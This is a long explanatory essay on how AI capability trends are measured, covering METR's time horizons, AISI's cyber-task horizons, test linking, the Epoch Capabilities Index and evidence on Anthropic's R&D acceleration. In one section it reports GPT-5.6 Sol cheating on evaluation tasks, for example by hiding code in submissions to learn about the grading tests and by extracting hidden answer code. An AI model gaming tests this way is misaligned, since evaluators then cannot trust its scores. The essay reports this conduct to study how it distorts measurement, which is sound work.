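Giving Opus 4.6 credit for the very easy tasks it occasionally fails shortens its estimated horizon, even though it raises the number of tasks solved. Under the fitted curve, such failures should almost never happen, so the fit can only accommodate them by making the whole curve shallower. Since there are no tasks beyond 30 hours to constrain the other end, the shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

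The drop from leaving out public tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had success rates between 0% and 50%, and Opus 4.6 scored between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that the newer model had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that it had memorized them. Barry suspects that the result instead shows how much a few tasks can matter. All of the horizons in the table are within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the interval was wide enough to cover this variation, but people usually quote the 12-hour estimate without it.

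### When the model cheats on the long tasks

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same kind of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

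METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest. At four months per doubling, that equals a year and a half of progress, and the difference comes entirely from how cheated attempts are scored. Marking them as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Marking them as successes credits it with the wrong skill, although the ability to find and exploit a flaw in a computer system is also worrying. Without cheating, Sol might have solved none, some or all of those tasks, so most of the range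 remains possible.

The result also mixes capability with propensity to cheat. METR says that cheating rates can depend on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the instructions. Two equally capable models could therefore get very different horizons because one cheats more. The difference will be greatest for models near the ceiling, whose estimates depend on a handful of long tasks.

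METR still had to judge the risk. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable with the evidence available. But if testers use the trend to interpret a model they can't measure, they can't also use it to tell whether the model has departed from the trend.

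### Which is more reliable, the level or the slope?

Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original study, argued in a January 2026 note for METR that the rate of growth was always the more important result. He says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is three and a half hours or six and a half. The trend can still be informative because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude, so twofold errors are small by comparison.

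His argument holds mathematically if the error is about the same for every model. Doubling every horizon adds one to each base-2 logarithm, which raises the line without changing its slope. The date when the line crosses any given level shifts by only one doubling time. Even a tenfold error shifts that date by only 3.3 doubling times, or about 13 months if horizons double every four months.

If the trend line is long enough, even a large error in the latest result changes its slope only a little. Replacing Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon with the noise-adjusted 7 hours 38 minutes cuts the horizon by more than a third, but lengthens the doubling time since GPT-4 by less than a tenth, from 4.7 months to 5.1.

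*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on November 29, 2026, found the same pattern. It dropped METR's assumption that each task's human time is known exactly, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since giving up after five hours is some evidence that a task takes longer than that. (Kwa says METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty.) The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is a pseudonymous blog post with code written almost entirely by AI, so it deserves less weight than a reviewed study, but the code is public and the result agrees with the simple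 calculation above.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious, because newer models' estimates depend on the longer tasks. In METR's January suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. If METR had the short tasks right but overestimated the longest by a factor of two, a measured rise from 15 minutes to 16 hours would be a rise from 15 minutes to 8 hours. That is five doublings instead of six, so over two years the doubling time would be 4.8 months instead of 4. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that such errors could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler identifies a possible bias in the other direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and growth would have been faster than the trend line shows. This can't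 be tested with the public data.

Acceleration is much harder to establish than growth because it depends on a short stretch at the end of the trend line. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, the best model of two months earlier. Taken literally, that is a doubling time of two months. If we use the noise-adjusted value for Opus 4.6 and leave GPT-5.2 at six hours, the doubling time becomes almost six months. GPT-5.2's horizon would probably need some adjustment too, so neither figure is a good estimate, and two adjacent points can't show whether growth is accelerating.

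Equal steps on the chart also may not represent equal gains in ability. METR's curve assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing the straight-line relationship with a *spline*, a flexible curve that follows the data but is constrained never to go down. Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, estimated from how all the models did on it. This is *item-response theory*, the statistical method behind computerized adaptive testing.

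They found that difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the best of METR's own versions. The advantage was mainly for GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

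Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled chart was almost identical to METR's. The line may be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading. However, they warn that nobody knows whether tasks longer than those in the suite will follow the same relationship. Difficulty could level off again beyond 30 hours, or rise steeply.

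Some critics suspect that the method produces a straight line whatever the data. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argues that METR tends to add models likely to advance the frontier, and that under a logistic curve each extra task solved will continue the trend almost automatically. A comment on the post replies that many other curves give the same exponential growth. METR also uses release dates only for the chart, not to estimate the horizons, so nothing in the fitting procedure could make models released a year apart differ by a constant factor. But METR chooses which models to test, and in August 2026 its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a published horizon.

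Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four models of growth to METR's data. They fit equally well and agree about the past but disagree strongly about the future, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The doubling time also depends on what we measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces METR's 50% success threshold with the point where a model's success rate drops below that of METR's human testers, who also fail more often on longer tasks. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's over the same period. If the human and AI curves have nearly the same slope, a small improvement by the AI moves their crossing point a long way, so this measure is likely to grow faster and be more fragile. Both measures are legitimate, but the slope of the trend is robust only once we have chosen one.

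### A trend in hacking ability

The AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to a dangerous capability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% time horizons on a suite of narrow cyber tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works from its finished code). AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on this suite.

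In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. This is a large revision for anyone preparing defences, because it raises the implied yearly growth in horizons from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend had predicted. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the beginning of a faster trend.

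So the slope isn't always stable. The February estimate passed the usual check, because leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But that check only measures how much the estimate depends on any one model already tested, not whether the next model will follow the same line. AISI's series was also too short to show what a normal departure from the trend looks like.

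The same two models also came close to solving the whole suite. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons.

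AISI keeps the limit so that the test still separates models and the results stay comparable over time. The low limit makes models that could use a longer run, mostly recent ones, look weaker than they are, so growth may also look slower. For a government that wants to know how dangerous the latest model is, AISI's simulated network attacks are more informative because they allow a much larger budget. The capped series is more useful for tracking the pace of change.

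Those simulations also show that a model's release date only approximates its position on the time axis. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete "Cooling Tower", the industrial range described earlier. A later checkpoint of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI has some independent support for rapid growth. METR tests models on software tasks, which overlap with hacking but cover a wider range of skills. From METR's results, AISI calculated that the 80% horizon on those tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The two suites give similar rates even though they use different tasks and human testers. But they share a method and largely the same models, so the agreement doesn't rule out a weakness common to both.

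### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Many critics accept that models are getting better at METR's tasks but doubt that this is much evidence of how they would do at real work. In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that it is hard to say what of substance the benchmark measures. He lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR acknowledges: a program must be able to score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also thinks the sample of human testers is too small and too closely connected to METR.

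METR concedes much of this in its replies. Its testers are skilled professionals, most from leading universities, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but Kwa agrees that top engineers would be faster. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, models do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Kwa adds that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so results on such tasks tend to overestimate performance elsewhere.

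METR's main defence is again that the slope of the trend carries over to other kinds of task better than the level does. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a version of the method to other tasks, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The data for individual benchmarks were noisy, but together they pointed to similar exponential growth. The levels differed greatly, with horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The method also works poorly in some areas. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding, in which the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed, and a later study by other researchers that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

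How much the objection matters depends on the danger in question. Hacking resembles the test tasks in that an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. But to know whether AI could take over AI development, we need to know how well it chooses research problems and judges results, and a program can't easily grade either.

METR addressed this in November 2026 with new tests, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on some capabilities is still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them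 useful, and the models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

These results support Witkin's claim that the famous trend line overstates what models can do in research, but they don't show that judgement has stopped improving. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

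Another way to avoid the pass-or-fail ceiling is to measure how much a model improves something. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimates that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The test has no perfect score, so it shouldn't saturate in the same way, although further gains may get harder as the contest record improves. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and METR has so far tried the method on only one task.

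The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises a separate objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that success half the time is a low standard for most work. He argues that Mythos Preview had not really exhausted METR's suite, because there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. This is a fair point for METR's tasks, since the 80% horizon is much shorter and lies well within the range of tasks METR has. However, the 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent. Both come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, so a change in results on the hardest tasks can shift the 80% horizon too. Kwa estimates that testing 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the standard to 80% didn't leave much room, because Mythos Preview solved the longest ones every time. High reliability also matters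 less to an attacker who can keep trying.

Marcus also cites a chart by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos Preview is close to the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the spring, this was a good reason to doubt that one striking result meant a general acceleration. Later evidence about Anthropic points the other way. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, scores for the company's models on its own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the finding covers only one company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

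## Keeping a trend line when the suite has to change

METR and AISI both ran short of hard tasks in 2026, so a trend line that lasts for years has to span several versions of a test. Because each version uses different items, a jump in scores between versions could come from the models or from the test. People who test schoolchildren ran into this problem decades ago.

### The American reading scores of 1986

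Since 1969, the National Assessment of Educational Progress has measured what American schoolchildren know. Its 1986 results showed that the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen sharply since 1984. It was hard to believe that children's reading had worsened so quickly, and the testers had changed the test between those years. Many of the reading questions were the same, but they came in a different order, next to questions on different subjects and with different time limits.

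To find out how much this mattered, the testers gave the 1984 and 1986 booklets to comparable groups of students in 1988. Students did worse on the same questions in the 1986 format, so a large part of the decline had come from the change in format. Albert Beaton, a statistician who investigated the anomaly with Rebecca Zwick, concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

The assessment now runs two tests. The content of the main one changes with what schools teach. The other, the long-term trend assessment, dates from the early 1970s and kept nearly the same content and procedures for three decades. When its managers modernized it in 2004, they gave the old and new versions to comparable groups in the same year to separate the effect of the new format from a change in the students.

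AI testers can copy the second idea more easily than the first. A reading test for nine-year-olds stays useful for 30 years because nine-year-olds don't change much, whereas the best AI models can go from failing nearly every item in a suite to solving nearly all of them in two or three years. But AI testers can give both versions of a test to the same model, and its answers to the first version won't affect its answers to the second.

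### Linking two versions

*Linking* is the statistical step that puts scores from two versions on one scale. It is necessary because each version's scale has an arbitrary zero. In the model behind computerized adaptive testing, the chance that a test-taker solves an item depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to all abilities and difficulties leaves every chance the same. Testers who calibrate two versions separately must therefore find the number to add to the second scale to match the first. They usually find it by keeping some of the old items, called *anchor items*, in the new version.

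Suppose ten anchors have an average difficulty of 0.40 on the old scale and −0.10 on the new one. The items haven't changed, so the difference must come from the scales, and adding 0.50 to any number on the new scale converts it to the old one. A model with an ability of 1.20 on the new scale would have 1.70 on the old.

The anchors won't all give the same shift. One might give 0.2 and another 0.9. If the ten shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. This error moves all models that took the new version by the same amount, so it affects only their comparisons with models that took just the old version. Testing more models does little to reduce it. If the best models improve by 0.6 a year, an error of 0.09 equals about two months of progress. After four links of the same quality, the error would be 0.19, or nearly four months.

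Linking also assumes that the anchors are as hard as they used to be. If two of the ten leak into the training data of newer models and therefore look easier by 1.0, the anchors' average difficulty on the new scale falls from −0.10 to −0.30, and testers add 0.70 instead of 0.50. Every model tested on the new version then looks 0.20 better than it is, including models that never saw the leaked items. Testers can look for anchors whose difficulty has changed much more than the others' and drop them, but this works only if most of the anchors have kept their original difficulty.

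Anchors that every new model solves are useless too, since the results don't show how easy the anchors are for those models. Testers therefore have to introduce the new version before the old one is saturated. The same applies if they link the versions by running several models on both, instead of by sharing items. Each of those models has to solve some items and fail others in each version.

### METR's change of tasks in January 2026

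METR's time horizon allows the suite to change without anchors because its scale is human working time, a unit that stays the same in every version. METR can place a new task on the scale by timing people or estimating how long they would take. If the times are accurate and the new tasks resemble the old ones, a model should get about the same horizon from either version.

The change from version 1.0 to version 1.1 in January 2026 tested this. METR removed 15 of the 170 old tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. It also updated 53 tasks, changing their definitions, their estimated human times or both. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. That left 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite.

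METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had tested on version 1.0. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available. A few very old ones, such as GPT-2, would have needed big changes to the harness, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. The table shows how the estimates changed for seven of the 14.

| Model | Horizon in version 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon in version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
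|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, raising the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

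The new doubling time since 2023 is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. As METR points out, this is less reassuring than it sounds, because that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. The old and new suites share many tasks, so their estimates should agree more closely than the interval allows.

Several things changed at once, including the harness and the selection of models, but METR ran the same three models on both sets of tasks in its old harness. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 56 and o3's rose from 94 to 116. o3's horizon was about 10 times as long as GPT-4o's on the old tasks and about 19 times as long on the new ones. The intervals are wide and some of this may be chance, but the pattern is the same as in the table.

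METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts that the new suite measures a slightly different quantity. That seems a reasonable trade, since the new suite has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

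But the change weakens the argument that METR's slope is trustworthy even if its levels are not. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the human times but kept the same tasks, and the doubling time barely moved. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%.

The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days in both versions. However, METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it reused their old estimates. Points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope, so the two figures were likely to be close however much the later models' estimates changed. If the three oldest models had also lost a third or more of their horizons on the new tasks, as the two versions of GPT-4 did, the long-run doubling time would be somewhat shorter.

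A trend based only on the 102 unchanged tasks would better show how much the new tasks matter, and METR has published data for both versions. This trend would have wide error bars at the top of the range, where the old suite was weakest.

Changing the analysis does much less damage to a series than changing the tasks. When METR corrected its curve-fitting in March 2026, it could apply the correction to results it already had, but it would have had no way to test retired models on a new task.

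### Longer tasks in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update, which added much longer tasks. The new results can still be plotted with the old ones because the axis is human working time, and longer tasks fall further along it.

The trend therefore depends on how well METR knows the human times for its longest tasks. Paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, and METR was already short of such data. Version 1.1 had measured times for only five of its long tasks, one fewer than version 1.0.

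A moderate error in those times could account for the difference between 3.6 months and the four months that METR's earlier chart showed. Over two years, the two doubling times lead to horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.6, so METR would only need to have overestimated the longest tasks by 60% relative to the short ones. Estimates for long tasks can be that far off. At either rate, the horizon grows eight- to tenfold in a year, and whether growth continues at that pace matters much more than which figure is right.

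Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. The plots would show another flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are not much harder for AI. If ten-hour and hundred-hour tasks were equally hard for AI, a small improvement could multiply the horizon by ten. METR's update has an appendix on such diagnostics.

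Open-ended tasks are harder to add to an existing trend line. Models do worse on them, so mixing them with checkable tasks would lower the horizons of new models compared with old ones tested only on checkable tasks. A separate series avoids this, but it starts with no past results.

### Repairing FrontierMath

Testers also need to change a suite when some of its items are wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) presents the corrected set that Epoch AI published in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 started with 50 problems and now has 43.

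The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Repairing the test set could not explain a rise that large, but it could easily explain a smaller one. A model that solved 20 of the original 50 problems would score 40%. With the same answers, its score would rise to 47% if testers dropped seven problems it failed, or fall to 30% if they dropped seven it solved. Correcting answer keys could change the score further.

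If a reference answer was wrong, testers can correct the old scores by regrading stored answers. If the question itself was wrong or ambiguous, they have to run the old models again, because the stored answers respond to a different question. Without regraded or repeated results, the new version needs its own trend line.

Epoch could have followed Beaton's maxim and left the errors alone, but a few wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. A model that solves 5% of the problems would fail most of the ones with wrong keys anyway. When a model solves 90%, the wrong keys may account for most of its remaining failures, and the test can no longer distinguish an excellent model from a perfect one.

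### Joining benchmarks that share no items

The methods so far extend one suite, but another approach can combine many different benchmarks, even when they share no items and no model has taken all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which presents the results on a rescaled axis. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers took part.

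The method gives each model m a single capability, C, and predicts its score on each benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The slope α is high if the benchmark's items are all about equally hard, because scores then rise from near zero to near 100% over a small range of capability.

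We can compare two models through benchmarks that connect them. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. A new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark and has not been run on the easy one. Let the easy benchmark's difficulty be 0 and both slopes be 1. A score of 73% then means that a model's capability is 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty, and 27% means that it is 1 unit below. So the old model's capability is 1, the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2 and the new model's capability is 3. We can also predict that the new model would score about 95% on the easy benchmark.

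The estimated gap between the models depends heavily on the slope. If the hard benchmark's slope is 2 instead of 1, a score of 27% puts the old model half a unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and 73% puts the new model half a unit above it. The same scores then give a gap of 1 unit instead of 2. Testers can't work out the slope from one or two models, so the method needs a good deal of overlap. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Even so, about four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. A program fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

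As with linking, only differences matter, so researchers have to choose the zero point. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. Today's best models would solve nearly all of WinoGrande, so their position relative to zero depends on a chain of harder benchmarks in between.

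The resulting scale agrees quite well with METR's. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had time horizons and tested it on the others. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. It also makes it tempting to calculate a horizon for a model that METR can't measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that extending METR's chart this way greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He bases this on data from OpenAI and Google about AI use inside the companies. The objection is sound, though it applies to METR's own tidy tasks as much as to the index. Even for tidy tasks, the formula gets less certain beyond the range of the data.

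### One number for many abilities

The index assumes a single number can represent what a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, but chose the simplest version to see whether it would work. It predicts most scores fairly well. Among the exceptions, several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A model's position therefore depends partly on which benchmarks it has scores for.

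In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined how much of the variation in models' scores one underlying factor can explain. Across 19 models and five benchmarks it explained 90%, partly because later models are better at everything. The share can be lower within a shorter period. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward.

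If models have become more specialized, a single index number describes them less well than it used to. But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. Saturation may also have contributed. When strong models all score near the top of a benchmark, the small remaining differences are largely noise, so scores on different benchmarks correlate less even if one ability still accounts for most of the real differences.

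The benchmarks in the index also change over time, because old ones saturate and new ones replace them. This can bend the trend line. Suppose coding improves by 1.0 a year and everything else by 0.5. If a quarter of the index measures coding, the index rises by 0.625 a year. If new benchmarks raise that share to half, it rises by 0.75, which is 20% faster, although neither rate of improvement has changed. The real index is not a simple weighted average, but it can have the same problem.

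Few models do well on a new benchmark at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard such benchmarks are. Models that make some headway on one may then get too much credit until more results come in. The newest part of the line is therefore the most likely to need revision, and people look at that part to see whether progress is speeding up.

### Is Anthropic's progress accelerating?

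Anthropic has set a threshold for its own research, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold and invited METR to examine the claim.

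The main public evidence from METR is the 1.9-fold acceleration mentioned earlier, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below and above Anthropic's threshold of two, so the index can't show whether Anthropic has reached it. METR was even less certain in its overall judgement, saying it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

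The threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, which makes it harder to tell whether it has been crossed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible for the acceleration. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi.

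The figure of 1.9 is a ratio of two slopes, so an error in either one affects it. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were a quarter higher than the one METR measured, the ratio would be about 1.5. The later slope covers only a year and includes three models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer unreleased models.

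The unreleased models are also important evidence that progress has sped up more than briefly. thezvi notes that someone who looks only at public models can explain the data as a single jump with Claude Mythos, with growth at the old rate otherwise. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. However, nobody outside Anthropic can run these models without the company's permission.

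METR also acknowledges that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. A shift towards coding like the one in the example above could turn a true ratio of 1.6 into 1.9. A shift of that size could make a constant rate of progress look like a near-doubling only if coding were improving about 37 times as fast as everything else. Otherwise, the content of the index would have to change far more.

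Besides the redacted evidence, METR had interviews and surveys in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them much faster. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average. METR treated the informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed doesn't translate directly into a company's speed. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other companies speed up too.

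McCandlish's agreement adds only a little evidence, because Anthropic supplied the data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics also doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. Still, the evidence favors some acceleration over none, since even the lower end of METR's interval is 1.5, though the size is much less certain. Anthropic could reduce one source of doubt, without revealing how it trains its models, by publishing the trend for only the benchmarks that were in the index both before and after October 2025. If progress on those also nearly doubled, changes to the index would not explain the increase.

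## What it takes to run the same test again

The case for fixed suites depends on other people being able to repeat the results. Repeating a test can mean four different things, and a result that holds up under one kind of repetition can fail under another.

### Four ways to repeat a test

In a *rerun*, the same team tests the same model with the same set-up. Reruns show how much a score varies by chance. They can't reveal a mistake in the set-up, because each rerun repeats it.

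In a *reproduction*, another team runs the same items from the published description, which can expose details that the description left out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. In this suite, an AI agent carries out 89 tasks by typing commands into a computer, and each task has a recommended amount of memory. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let it go over briefly. A mismatch like this doesn't show which team's result is better, and even a match wouldn't prove the test sound, since both teams could be using the same faulty grader.

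A *replication* uses new items written to the same plan, so it can test whether a result holds beyond the original items. If a model does worse on the new items, it may have memorized the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. To help tell which, testers can also run models trained before the old items were published. If those models do worse too, the new items are probably harder.

*Regrading* applies a different scoring rule to stored attempts without running the model again, so any change in the score comes from the grading. METR scored one set of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol in different ways and got estimates ranging from 11 hours to more than 270. But regrading can't show what a model would have done with clearer instructions or more time. It may also require more than transcripts. On Terminal-Bench, the grader runs tests on the files that the agent leaves behind, so testers have to keep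 those files as well.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the *temperature* setting controls how it picks one. At zero it always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. A model at temperature zero should therefore give the same response to the same prompt every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which one large open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

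The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The order of addition affects the result, and a language model performs billions of additions for each token.

The order of the additions changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which someone sending the same request twice can't see or control. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the more common explanation, that parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because a chip that repeats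 the same multiplication of two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same answer each time.

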